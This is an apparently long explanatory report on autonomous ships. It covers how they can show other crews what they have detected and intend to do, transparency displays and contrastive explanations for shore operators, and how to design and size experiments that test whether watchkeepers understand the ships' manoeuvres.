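Letters 30 centimetres high are readable at about 200 metres at best. If a ferry at 5 knots and a kayak at 3 knots approach each other head-on, the paddler has 50 seconds to read them before the two meet. This may be enough on a canal, where the ferry can stop quickly. A cargo ship at 12 knots would need to warn a kayaker about a mile ahead, five minutes before it arrived. Its letters would need to be at least 2.7 metres high, and nearer 5 metres to be readable without strain. Shipowners already paint their names in larger letters along ships' sides, but a kayaker in the ship's path sees only the bow and the front of the superstructure.

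Arrows can be read from farther away than words, but they can mislead. When a ferry turns to starboard, it moves to the left as seen by someone ahead and to the right as seen by someone astern, so the front and rear signs need opposite arrows. A rower on the ferry's starboard side would see it turn towards them, which an arrow pointing left or right cannot show. A kayaker ahead could also read a left arrow as either "I am going left" or the instruction "pass on the left", and the two readings would send the kayak to opposite sides.

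If a lamp on the ferry lights up whenever the ferry detects somebody, every paddler in view will assume that the ferry has seen them. The designer could instead put a ring of lamps around the ferry and light the one that faces the detected craft. Suppose the ring has 36 lamps, each covering 10 degrees. At 100 metres, one lamp covers a strip of water about 17 metres wide, so two kayaks closer together than that could still share a lamp when the ferry had detected only one of them. But a kayaker on the far side of the ferry would not be misled.

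A dark lamp may mean that the ferry has not detected the kayak, that the display is broken, or that the ferry is not using the display. A separate light showing that the display is working would remove some of this doubt, but only for people who had learned what the light meant. Residents who pass the ferry every week could learn the signals, but a visitor in a hired kayak would see them for the first time on the water.

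### How the methods compare

| | Range | Equipment the other crew needs | Information carried | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chart | Wherever both ends are online | An internet connection and a screen | Detection, including vessel type and sensor | The picture is out of date, or nobody looks at it |
| Spoken answer | Tens of miles by VHF | A radio | Any of the five items, one question at a time | The software mishears, or gives a fluent answer with no sensor data behind it |
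| Hull display | About 200 metres with 30-centimetre letters, and up to a mile with very large ones | None | Detection, mode and the next move | People misread the sign or think it is meant for them |

The methods could also contradict one another. If a ship's voice system uses one copy of the track list and its chart uses another, a watchkeeper might hear that the ship has detected them but see on the screen that it has not. All the methods should therefore use the same list as the collision avoidance system, with the same time stamp. If they still disagree, the watchkeeper should assume that the ship has not detected them.

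## What the shore operator's display should show

An operator in a remote operations centre can correct an autonomous ship's mistake, while the watchkeeper on a crewed ship can only react to it. The operator has to judge the software's plan, overrule a bad one in time, and often answer radio calls for the ship. Under the MASS Code, remote operators should receive context, task status and feedback on commands, but designers decide how to show this on a screen.

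People who supervise automation tend to become complacent or bored, or to trust the system too much or too little, according to the University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024), a summary of a doctoral thesis. The more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively, a problem that van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir discuss in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022). An operator whose ships have given way correctly several hundred times has little reason to study the next crossing closely, so the display has to make a bad plan easy to spot.

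### From officers' tasks to layers of information

For the thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe, a researcher at the classification society DNV, observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work to find out what an operator needs. Van de Merwe's slides for a 2023 talk (*Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*) list the other sources, which include the collision rules, written procedures, case studies and workshops with experts.

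Goal-directed task analysis breaks a job down into goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. In the crossing, one goal is to keep clear of the northbound ship. To do this, an officer must decide which ship gives way, and to decide that, the officer needs to know the visibility and the other ship's bearing and type. When software makes these decisions, the operator has to check them, and so needs to know what information the software used and what it decided.

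This produces a long list of items without indicating how many to show at once. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) expected that showing all of them would overload the operator, while showing one or two would hide how the software reached its decision. They sorted the list using the four stages of information handling in a model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000): acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Engineers had used the model to choose which parts of a job to automate. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, a companion paper by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), turns the stages into layers of a display that show what the system has perceived, its reasoning, its decisions and its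 planned actions.

Software works through these stages from perception to action, but the display starts with the later ones. Van de Merwe and colleagues reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and looks for the reasons afterwards. Their simplest sample screen is a radar picture of a head-on meeting. The letters "GW" show that the ship intends to give way, a line shows its planned track for the next 18 minutes, and a table gives its current and next actions.

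The next screen adds the reasoning. The ship on a collision course turns red, and another ship that matters during the manoeuvre turns orange. Short labels give the types of encounter and vessel, and an indicator around the autonomous ship shows where it could manoeuvre within six minutes. The fullest screen adds the status of the sensors and a green circle around every vessel the software has detected. Two navigators, with 5 and 19 years' experience, described aloud how they thought the system would resolve five sample situations, and the designers revised the screens accordingly.

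The planned manoeuvre on the sample screen is a starboard turn of 12 degrees, which an operator would understand at once but another crew might not notice. The layers do not show how a manoeuvre looks from the other ship, although the software could calculate this from the tracks it already has. The operator has good reason to want this information, because they will have to answer the other crew's radio call.

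### The layers in the crossing

Suppose the display alerts the operator when the two cargo ships are 8 miles apart, 28 minutes before they would collide and 7 minutes before the planned turn.

| Layer | What the operator sees | What the operator can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and planned action | Give way. Turn to 120° in 7 minutes, keep 12 knots, pass astern at 1.5 miles, then resume 090° | Whether the manoeuvre is sensible, and how long is left to change it |
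| Reasoning | The crewed ship in red, marked as crossing and power-driven, with a CPA of zero in 28 minutes and Rule 15 beside it. A trawler to the south in orange, because the turn brings the ship closer to it | Whether the software has classified the encounter correctly |
| Perceived information | Every track, with the vessel's type, the sensor that found it and the time of the last detection. The state of the radar, cameras and AIS receiver | Whether anything is missing or out of date |

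An 18-minute track would be too short here. The closest approach comes about 17 minutes after the turn, or 24 minutes after the alert, so the track would end before the ships had passed.

Putting the decision first can also hide a missed detection. If the software has not detected the crewed ship, the decision layer shows the autonomous ship holding 090° with nothing to avoid, and the reasoning layer shows no risk, just as they would if no ship were there. The operator can notice the missed ship only by comparing the software's tracks with an independent source, such as the raw radar picture or live video. A separate program should therefore make this comparison continuously and sound an alarm when, for example, the AIS receiver reports a ship where the software has no track. That alarm would miss a trawler without AIS, so the raw radar picture should also be easy to open.

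The operator also needs to know the deadline for overruling the software. The operator should take over before the range falls to 3 miles, at least 11 minutes before the collision, because the crewed ship's watchkeeper may act alone inside that range. A 60-degree turn at 2 miles, with 7 minutes left, would still give a CPA of 1 mile, but by then the two ships might both be manoeuvring. A countdown to the 3-mile limit would therefore be more useful than a countdown to the collision.

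If a watchkeeper on another ship calls on VHF, the operator can read most of the answer from the decision layer. The display should also show what the ship has already told others, including its broadcast route, its mode and any reply from a voice system. If the software has announced a turn to 120° and the operator slows the ship instead, the watchkeeper will keep expecting the turn unless the display prompts the operator to correct the announcement.

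### Experiments on the layers

Researchers usually judge such displays by the operator's situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. They also measure mental workload and how well the operator does the task.

The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues narrowed 1,714 search results to 17 controlled experiments. More than half were military, many of them about drones, and none concerned shipping. Where people responded to an automated system's proposals or supervised it, the evidence suggested that transparency improved situation awareness and performance without adding workload. A fuller screen gives people more to read, but it also leaves them less to work out for themselves. The benefit varied with the task, the type of automation and how well designers had integrated the new information into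 the main display. Two earlier reviews had found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

For the maritime experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues prepared 70 traffic situations in a desktop simulator, covering crossings, head-on meetings, overtaking and encounters with no risk of collision. In half of them, obstacles such as a buoy or another vessel restricted the ship's choice of manoeuvre. The participants were to act as supervisors and assess how understandable each situation was. According to the thesis, 34 navigators took part, and transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload.

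This is the best evidence that the layers help, because the study was a controlled experiment with trained navigators. The finding on workload is less secure, because a comparison with 34 people will often miss a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation, even if each person tries every version of the display. The situations were also simpler than many at sea. The ship was never in conflict with more than one other vessel at a time, and the designers left out bad weather, technical failures and the risk of grounding. Reading all the layers may take much more effort in a crowded strait than in a single encounter.

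Another Norwegian group tested how well operators do when they see only the system's decision. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, recruited seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. The students were asked to imagine supervising eight ships from a remote operations centre. When a ship sent an alert, a student went to a bridge simulator and found a suggested route drawn on the ECDIS, with at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre was due. They could follow the route or steer their own. An experienced navigator had drawn all the routes in advance and deliberately made four of the eight worse, though none led to a collision. The students believed that a real system had produced the routes.

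On scales from 0 to 100, the students rated the system's accuracy at 60 on average and its trustworthiness at 58, although half its suggestions were poor. They rated their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions lower, at 44. They rated the importance of understanding its reasoning at 87, but their understanding of how it built its picture of the situation at 40. Individual ratings varied widely. Comfort, for example, ranged from 16 to 75.

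Almost all of the students misread one suggested route. Two ships were approaching from starboard, and the route passed astern of the nearer one, then turned to port to leave more room for the other. The students thought it would take them ahead of both ships. A line on a chart shows where the ship will go, but not where the other ships will be when it gets there. All seven students asked for a trial function that would fast-forward the encounter. Four wanted to see which collision rules the system had applied and its justification for the manoeuvre, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account.

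A later study gave navigators much of this. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) built layers out of labels, diagrams and simulations and tested them on nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured situation awareness by stopping the simulator and questioning participants about the traffic. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next, which fits the students' request for a trial function. But the layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making.

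That tendency is a serious problem for an operator whose job is to catch bad plans. A smooth animation can make a manoeuvre look safe, but the software that planned the manoeuvre also produces the animation. If the software has recorded the trawler's course wrongly, the simulated trawler will also move the wrong way. A trial function should therefore let the operator change the assumptions, for example by making the other ship turn or hold its course.

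### Why this manoeuvre and not another

An operator who doubts a plan usually has another one in mind, so "Why are you turning to starboard?" often means "Why don't you just slow down?" A contrastive explanation answers the second question by comparing the chosen manoeuvre with the alternative. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating such explanations from the calculations a collision avoidance system already performs.

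Like most collision avoidance systems, their planner chooses the candidate path with the lowest total cost. Each path τ in the set T keeps a fixed change of course and speed from the autopilot's settings. In a situation S, the total cost φ of a path and the chosen path τ* are:

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ), summed over all the costs f in the set F

τ* = the path in T with the lowest φ(S, τ)

Every five seconds, the planner calculates seven costs, which cover the risk of collision, breaches of the COLREGs, switching between manoeuvres, departure from the planned speed, departure from the planned course, and changes in speed and in course since the last calculation.

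The method compares τ* with the original route and with one other path. To find the other path, it filters the candidates by a feature that a navigator would recognise, such as a turn to port, a lower speed or a path closer to the original route. From those that remain, it takes the one with the lowest total cost. An operator who asks about a port turn therefore sees the best port turn available. For an alternative τ′, the method then finds the costs on which the chosen path does better:

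F_exp = { f in F : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′) }

and picks the one with the greatest improvement:

f_exp = the cost in F_exp with the lowest value of f(S, τ*) − f(S, τ′)

F_exp is empty only if the two paths have identical costs. If the chosen path were worse on at least one cost and better on none, its total would be higher, and the planner would not have chosen it.

A raw cost value means little to a navigator, so the software translates it into familiar terms, showing collision risk as a CPA in miles and a breach of the rules as a rule number. A text template then puts this information into a short sentence on the screen.

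The costs below, for the autonomous ship at a range of 6 miles, are invented to illustrate the method in the crossing. The passing distances are calculated.

| | Turn 30° to starboard (chosen) | Hold course | Turn 30° to port | Slow to 6 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPA | 1.55 miles | 0 | 1.55 miles | 1.9 miles |
| Collision risk | 8 | 100 | 8 | 5 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Switching between manoeuvres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
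| Departure from planned speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Departure from planned course | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Change of speed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Change of course | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 120 | 45 | 29 |

The starboard turn has the lowest total. Its greatest improvement over holding course is in collision risk, which falls by 92, so the screen would show that the turn gives a CPA of 1.5 miles instead of zero. The port turn gives the same CPA and differs only in breaking the rules, because it takes the ship across the other's bow. For that comparison, the screen would cite Rule 15.

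The comparison with slowing down is less satisfactory because the method reports only where the chosen path is better. The greatest improvement, 18, is in keeping to the planned speed, so the screen would show that the turn avoids a reduction of 6 knots. It would not show that slowing down would widen the CPA by about a third of a mile. An operator who cared more about distance than punctuality might have chosen to slow down. If the designer had set the two speed penalties at half these values, slowing down would total 17 and the planner would choose it. The display could add the alternative's biggest advantage to the sentence.

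The method also needs a planner that scores each path by adding up separate costs, which software trained to copy navigators' rudder commands might not do. It can compare only the paths the planner considered. An officer might prefer to turn 60 degrees and gradually ease back, as Cockcroft and Lameijer recommend, but a planner that tests only fixed changes of course won't have considered that path. If the software has missed a vessel, it will still produce a fluent explanation that leaves that vessel out.

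An explanation that appears as the ship starts to turn is little use to an operator deciding whether to stop the turn. Jose and colleagues therefore run the planner on a simulated future in five-second steps until it first departs from the original route. In the crossing, an alert at 8 miles would require about 85 steps. Each step relies on a prediction of the other ship's movement, so earlier explanations are more likely to be wrong.

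### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tested the explanations on four experienced mariners who held or had held senior deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four encounters in calm conditions on a ferry route and decided whether to accept the system's manoeuvre or take over. They could pause and rewind the videos. The screen showed the proposed path, the original route and one alternative on a map, with the explanations beside it.

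All four officers accepted the manoeuvres in the two encounters with a single vessel. When two vessels approached head-on, three of the four declined because they wanted to talk to the other vessels and choose a different manoeuvre, one that broke a collision rule. One officer declined in the last encounter, where the ship had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another.

The three officers declined because they wanted something the display did not offer. It let them accept the plan or take control of the vessel, but an operator who wants to settle a passing with another crew needs a radio and a way to carry out the agreed manoeuvre. In the 2023 talk, van de Merwe warned that transparency has limited effect on people who have no means of control. The planner has already calculated the alternatives, so the operator could select one instead of steering by hand. Three of the four officers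 wanted to choose the alternative themselves, though one suggested that the software could offer a first option.

In a questionnaire, the officers rated the explanations generally useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough for their decision, and their answers suggested that the explanations slowed their reactions. One officer said that in the first encounter the path on the map had been clear enough without the explanations. Another thought the explanations could reduce reaction times when several ships were involved.

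The study was exploratory, and its results support only modest conclusions. Every encounter came with explanations, so there is no way to tell whether the officers would have decided differently without them. The researchers picked the alternatives by hand and told the officers beforehand about the idea behind contrastive explanations. The simulated vessel was an 8-metre boat capable of 34 knots, the system had perfect data on every other vessel's position, and the other vessels always went straight ahead. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the enthusiasm may be due to novelty. One officer expected explanations to be more useful on large ships, where slow response makes a poor choice harder to undo.

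### When to explain

Explanations take time to read, and this matters more the more ships an operator supervises. Suppose an operator supervises eight ships, as Madsen's students imagined doing, and each ship raises a flag at random, on average once every half hour. If a flag takes a minute to deal with, there is a 21 per cent chance that one of the other seven ships will raise another before the operator finishes. If reading explanations stretches the minute to 90 seconds, the chance rises to about 30 per cent. But if an explanation saves the operator from working out the traffic by hand, it could shorten the minute to 40 seconds, which would cut the chance to about 14 per cent.

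The 34 navigators in the DNV researcher's experiment showed no increase in workload, while the four officers felt slowed down. This may be because the officers had sentences and an alternative path to read on top of the basic layers, and because the traffic in two of their four encounters was simple enough to understand at a glance.

Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on request. This keeps the screen clear in easy encounters, but operators must suspect that something is wrong before they ask. The students who misread the line that bent to port could have asked for an explanation, but an operator who mistakes a bad plan for a good one would not think to ask. Jose and colleagues also suggest tying explanations to the type of encounter. A rule based on the number of vessels that influenced the plan would be simple to program.

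The costs could provide a better trigger for showing the explanation. In the worked example, the starboard turn beats holding course by 100, which no operator needs to think about, but it beats slowing down by only 9, so a small change in the designer's settings could have reversed the choice. The software could show its explanation unasked whenever the cost of the best alternative of a different kind is within a set margin of the chosen path's cost, and otherwise wait for a request. This would not help with a vessel the software had missed, so the separate check on detection would still have to run all the time.

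*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* proposes a display that estimates the operator's state as they work and adjusts what it explains, and when. The measures it discusses include brain activity, behaviour and performance. The review finds that unsafe actions by operators cluster in handovers and emergencies, when people most need information and have least time to read it. An adaptive display might help then, but it could also confuse the operator. If it hides the reasoning layer because it has classed the operator as overloaded, the operator may take the empty space to mean that there is no risk. The display should therefore show a marker wherever the software has removed a layer.

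Seafarers seem open to such systems but not eager to follow them. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed people connected with the Antwerp Maritime Academy and received 66 complete responses, about half of them from captains and officers of the watch. Respondents imagined being a master who arrives on the bridge late, during a close encounter, much like a shore operator whom a ship has just alerted. They first assessed the traffic from chart and AIS images, then saw the same images with an "assistant" that gave its decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it.

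Participants' trust in the assistant was much the same in a clear encounter and in an ambiguous one with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. On a five-point scale, they tended to disagree that the assistant was unreliable or deceptive, but were neutral on positive statements about trusting it. Most disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do. Neither age nor experience at sea made a statistically significant difference.

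The assistant was always right, and the respondents had mostly judged the situations correctly already, so its advice could change little. The survey therefore cannot show whether an explanation would help people catch a wrong decision or persuade them to accept it. A score for "rudder" shows which control mattered but not why, and is much less informative than a CPA or a rule number. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 100 did not finish it, and it used still images, which are a poor substitute for moving traffic. Still, asking people for their own view before showing them the software's is a promising way to counter passive decision-making if there is time, as there is at 8 miles in the crossing but probably not with 60 seconds left.

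In their comments, the respondents valued the assistant's help in building a picture of the traffic and the reassurance it offers young officers. They worried about faulty sensors, false satellite positions, too many alarms, and traffic in which one encounter leads to the next. Many of their concerns were about dependence on the assistant. One wrote that "the OOW [officer of the watch] would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic on their own. Jose and colleagues designed their explanations for supervisors with a nautical background. An operator who has never judged a crossing unaided can read that a port turn would breach Rule 15, but is less likely to notice when the software has applied the wrong rule.

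## Testing whether other crews understand the ship

People can misjudge how well they understand a ship's software. Madsen and colleagues had seven students check suggested routes in a bridge simulator, then asked how well they had understood the system's reasoning. Those who rated their understanding highly were not clearly better at deciding when to take over. In one scenario, five of the seven took over although experts who had assessed the scenario saw no need, and two of the five steered into a close-quarters situation. In interviews afterwards, they still believed they had read the traffic correctly.

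A test of whether other crews understand an autonomous ship should record what watchkeepers predict the ship will do and what they do themselves. The testers should set the pass marks beforehand, so that the ship can fail.

### Five measures

The most direct measure is whether a watchkeeper can predict the ship's next action. Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) measured this for crewed ships in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*. Nineteen Swedish navigators sailed encounters between three ships in a full bridge simulator at Chalmers in Gothenburg, with one navigator on each bridge. Before each run, they spent about ten minutes studying the paused traffic and wrote down what they would do and what they expected the other two ships to do. In about half the runs, they could consult Wärtsilä's AIM program.

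The researchers then compared the navigators' 109 predictions with what the other ships did. The navigators got 48 right, 19 roughly right and 42 wrong. They scored 61.5 per cent if the roughly right answers count and 44 per cent if they don't, so testers should choose the scoring rule before they see any results.

These scores measure how well crews predict one another. The researchers also compared the predictions with the manoeuvres AIM proposed on the other ships' bridges, which an autonomous ship running AIM would have carried out. Only 56 of 110 predictions, or 51 per cent, matched AIM's first choice. The gap between 51 and 61.5 per cent could easily be due to chance, but the 51 per cent figure is the nearest thing to a measurement of how well watchkeepers would predict AIM.

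Wrong predictions often did no harm. In 51 of 58 runs the navigators kept wholly or largely to their own plans, partly because it made little difference to them whether a give-way ship turned or slowed down. A test therefore has to record navigators' actions as well as their predictions. *Behaviour of Navigators in Critical Traffic Situations*, Limbach's study of experienced navigators in an early radar simulator, recorded measures that would still work today: the range at which they began to avoid the other ship, the kind and number of their manoeuvres, and their largest change of heading.

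The table applies the measures to the crossing, in which the autonomous ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at a range of 6 miles. The pass marks are examples.

| Measure | How to record it | The ship or its aid fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Pause the simulator at 7 miles, blank the screens and ask what the other ship will do in the next five minutes | Fewer than 85 per cent of answers are right |
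| Recognition time | The watchkeeper presses a button when sure that the ship is giving way | The typical time exceeds five minutes, or anybody takes more than nine |
| Action | Log every change of course or speed, the CPA and any radio call | Watchkeepers leave their course although the ship is giving way properly |
| Workload | A questionnaire, an eye tracker and a count of other vessels noticed | Watchkeepers miss a third vessel more often with the aid than without it |
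| Trust | Ask how likely the ship is, from 0 to 100 per cent, to do what it has announced | The average answer is more than 10 points above the share of announcements the ship carries out |

Recognition has a nine-minute limit because the ships take that long after the turn to come within 3 miles of each other, where the watchkeeper may act alone. Pausing the simulator interrupts the watch, so the testers should time recognition in separate runs without pauses. Some watchkeepers will never press the button. Leaving them out would make the ship's intentions look clearer than they are, so the testers should count them as slower than everyone who pressed it and report the median.

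Radio calls may be too rare to analyse. The Gothenburg navigators hardly used VHF, and the researchers dropped that measure. If participants rarely call, a test cannot show whether an aid reduces the need to call.

Testers need more than a watchkeeper's average answer to measure trust. Suppose the autonomous ship announces 20 manoeuvres and carries out 16, and a watchkeeper's estimates of how likely it is to carry out each one average 95 per cent. The watchkeeper trusts the ship 15 points too much. Someone who answered 80 per cent every time would match the ship's reliability exactly but would have no idea which announcements to doubt. The testers should therefore also compare the answers given before manoeuvres the ship carried out with those given before manoeuvres it didn't.

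Watchkeepers' actions are a stricter test than their opinions or prediction scores. In some runs, the ship should announce a turn and then hold its course. If watchkeepers without the aid act at 3 miles in these runs and those with it wait until 2, the aid has made the encounter more dangerous, even if they like it and it raises their prediction scores in every other run.

### Choosing the encounters

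A test with people can cover only a few dozen encounters, whereas a computer can simulate many thousands. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine the two. A program generates encounters, runs the collision avoidance system through them and scores the results. It then creates more encounters like those the system handled badly. An experienced tester checks samples, investigates odd results and runs cases by hand. The paper is a discussion by researchers at DNV and reports no trial of its own.

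The scoring program can check passing distances and formalised rules, but it needs another criterion to find manoeuvres that other crews may misread. It could, for example, flag every encounter in which the change in bearing stayed below 2.4 degrees in the three minutes after the turn, which is too little for a watchkeeper to be sure that the ship had turned. The testers could then show some of the flagged encounters to people.

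The selection should cover at least six kinds of encounter:

| Encounter | What the autonomous ship does | The misreading to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Gives way in half the runs and stands on in the rest | The watchkeeper expects the wrong ship to move |
| Head-on | Turns early, when land lies to starboard | The watchkeeper expects a starboard turn and gets a port turn |
| Overtaking | Approaches near the boundary between overtaking and crossing | Each side thinks the other must keep clear |
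| Fog | Sees the crewed ship with infrared cameras | The watchkeeper applies Rule 19 while the software applies Rules 15 to 17 |
| Several ships | Turns for a third vessel | The watchkeeper thinks the turn is for them |
| System failure | Misses the crewed ship, or stops in a traffic lane | The watchkeeper waits for a manoeuvre that won't come |

Two of these misreadings occurred in the Gothenburg study. In its head-on encounter, AIM first suggested that one ship turn to port at 12 miles, away from the land and other traffic. Only one participant had considered that. In another encounter, one ship approached from close to 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the boundary for overtaking. Some navigators wrongly thought it was overtaking and therefore had to keep clear.

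The correct answer must also vary between encounters. If the autonomous ship turns to starboard in eight encounters out of ten, a participant who always answers "starboard" scores 80 per cent without understanding the ship's intentions.

Madsen and colleagues took their eight scenarios from real ferry crossings in a Norwegian fjord. In their method, independent experts decide whether an operator should intervene, and any scenario on which they disagree is left out. This suits a test of operators, because scoring them requires an agreed correct decision. In a test of other crews, predictions can be checked against what the ship goes on to do, so testers can keep the disputed encounters, which are probably where crews will misunderstand each other at sea.

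### Aids and participants

To find out which aids help, testers need runs with no aid, with each aid alone and with all of them together. Four aids (a mode mark, a broadcast route, a chart of detected vessels and spoken answers) make six conditions, and testing each condition in six kinds of encounter takes 36 runs. At 25 minutes a run, as in Gothenburg, one participant would need 15 hours to complete them all.

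Each participant can instead sail a few combinations, on a schedule that covers all 36 across the group. For a fair comparison, the same person should sail the same encounter with and without the aid, but they would recognise it the second time. The Gothenburg researchers never gave anyone the same encounter twice, so they had to compare different people. Another way is to disguise the encounter by changing the ships' names and rotating the whole scene, so that the northbound ship steers east. A mirror image would not work, because it would swap the give-way and stand-on roles. Half the participants should have the aid in their first run and half in their second.

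Participants should not know which ships are autonomous unless the test condition includes a mode mark. The traffic should mix autonomous ships with ships that people steer from other bridges. Afterwards, the testers can ask participants to pick out the autonomous ones. Weber and colleagues compare this to a Turing test, because an officer on another ship will not know that software is steering if it manoeuvres as expected. Testers still need the prediction score, since an officer who can't tell the difference may predict both kinds of ship badly.

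All 19 navigators in Gothenburg were Swedish men, and seven of them were students. A useful test needs pilots as well as officers from several countries, because seafarers disagree about the rules, as Miyoshi's survey found for fog. It also needs fishing skippers and leisure sailors, who rarely appear in the research. Results should be reported separately for each group. If officers make up four fifths of the sample and score 95 per cent while skippers score 45, the ship appears to pass with an average of 85.

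A skipper should be tested with a low viewpoint, a small radar and something to do on deck, rather than on a ship's bridge. Game software can simulate these conditions cheaply. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues simulated a coastal trading vessel in the Baltic with Unity 3D, a video game engine. Testers could take a laptop version to a fishing harbour, though it would leave out motion and glare.

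### How many encounters

Suppose watchkeepers correctly predict what the autonomous ship will do 60 per cent of the time without an aid, close to the Gothenburg baseline, and the testers hope that broadcasting its route will raise this to 85 per cent. Each participant sails the same encounter with and without the broadcast route. In 55 per cent of these pairs the participant is right both times, and in 10 per cent wrong both times. In 30 per cent the participant is right only with the aid, and in 5 per cent only without it.

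Only the pairs that change carry information about the aid. Let b be the share that improve and c the share that get worse. The number of pairs needed is about

n = (1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²))² / (b − c)²

Here b + c is 0.35 and b − c is 0.25, so n is (1.160 + 0.450)² / 0.0625, or 41.5, and the testers need 42 pairs. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, meaning that an aid with no effect would appear to have one in about 5 tests out of 100. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, meaning that about 80 tests out of 100 would detect an aid that worked this well.

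About 15 of the 42 pairs should change. If 13 improve and 2 get worse, the chance of a split at least this uneven by luck alone is less than 1 in 100. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation for 42 pairs gives a power of about 77 per cent. Planning for 50 pairs compensates for this and allows for a few dropouts.

The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If the aid raised correct predictions only to 75 per cent, with 22.5 per cent of pairs improving and 7.5 per cent getting worse, the test would need 103 pairs. Comparing several aids also raises the number, because each comparison adds another chance of a false result. To test the four aids and their combination against no aid, the testers could use a 1 per cent significance level for each of the five comparisons, which would take 63 pairs each.

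Showing that an autonomous ship is no worse than a crewed one is harder still. Vasanthan and colleagues note that regulators expect new designs to be at least as safe as conventional ones, but that there is no easy way to measure the human standard. One possible comparison is how well watchkeepers predict what each kind of ship will do. Suppose the two kinds are equally predictable, and in 40 per cent of pairs the watchkeeper is right about only one of the two ships. Showing that the autonomous ship is less than 10 percentage points worse would take about 250 pairs.

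Dangerous misreadings should be rare, and rare events need large tests. If no watchkeeper misreads the ship in 60 encounters, the true rate p could still be above zero. The highest plausible rate is the one at which 60 clean encounters in a row would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9 per cent

Sixty encounters without a misreading show only that the misreading rate is probably below 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, a ship that met ten others a day would be misread about once every two days. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take 299 encounters without a misreading, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take nearly 3,000. A single misreading in the 60 would raise the upper limit on the rate from 4.9 to 7.7 per cent.

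### Why one person's runs are not independent

All these calculations assume that each pair adds independent information. Ten runs by one watchkeeper add less than one run by each of ten watchkeepers, because the same person's habits and misunderstandings recur. This effect can be strong. In Madsen and colleagues' 56 runs, one student took over in seven of the eight scenarios, catching all four poor routes but overriding three of the four good ones, while another took over only twice. Treating the 56 runs as independent decisions would overstate how much the experiment shows about navigators in general.

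Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by a factor:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per person and ρ is the similarity between runs by the same person, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Suppose ρ is 0.3, which the testers would have to check in a pilot study. If 14 watchkeepers complete three pairs each, their 42 pairs provide as much information as 42 / 1.6, or about 26, independent pairs. Matching 42 independent pairs would take 23 watchkeepers and 69 pairs. With 19 navigators, as in the Gothenburg study, and three pairs each, the power would be about 73 per cent.

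The correction also applies when there are no misreadings. If ten watchkeepers each complete six encounters without a misreading, the 60 encounters count as only 24 independent ones, and the true misreading rate could be as high as 12 per cent.

Baldvinsson's thesis provides another example. Navigators who spent more time manoeuvring reported less effort, with a rank correlation of −0.54 and a p-value of 0.045. That p-value fits 14 observations, presumably two from each of the seven navigators. With seven independent observations, the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.2, which is not significant.

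Watchkeepers who have seen the software fail will look for the next failure, so each person can provide only one result showing how they react to a failure they do not expect. To show that fewer than 5 per cent of watchkeepers would wait too long for a turn that never comes, the testers need about 60 people, all of whom must act in time.

### Experiments with crews who meet autonomous ships

Most of the evidence on transparency comes from people who supervise an autonomous ship. Van de Merwe's 34 navigators, Madsen's students and the four officers who judged the contrastive explanations all had that role. So did the 26 participants in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, who dealt with a vessel approaching from starboard. The five people in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) were also supervisors, and overrode a real autonomous vessel in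 a harbour basin while imagining they were responsible for ten ferries.

The rules encourage this imbalance. Paragraph 9.12 of IMO's Code calls for simulation, component tests and system tests, and for remote operators to help validate the system in realistic scenarios before it is certified. It does not call for the crews of other ships to take part.

Few experiments take the other side of the encounter, and each has a serious gap:

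| Experiment | Participants | What they met | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceição and colleagues | 110 people online and 33 in a simulator game | Ships labelled manned, unmanned or unknown | Any difference in how the ships behaved |
| Baldvinsson | 7 experienced navigators | A ship that did not follow normal practice | An autonomous ship |
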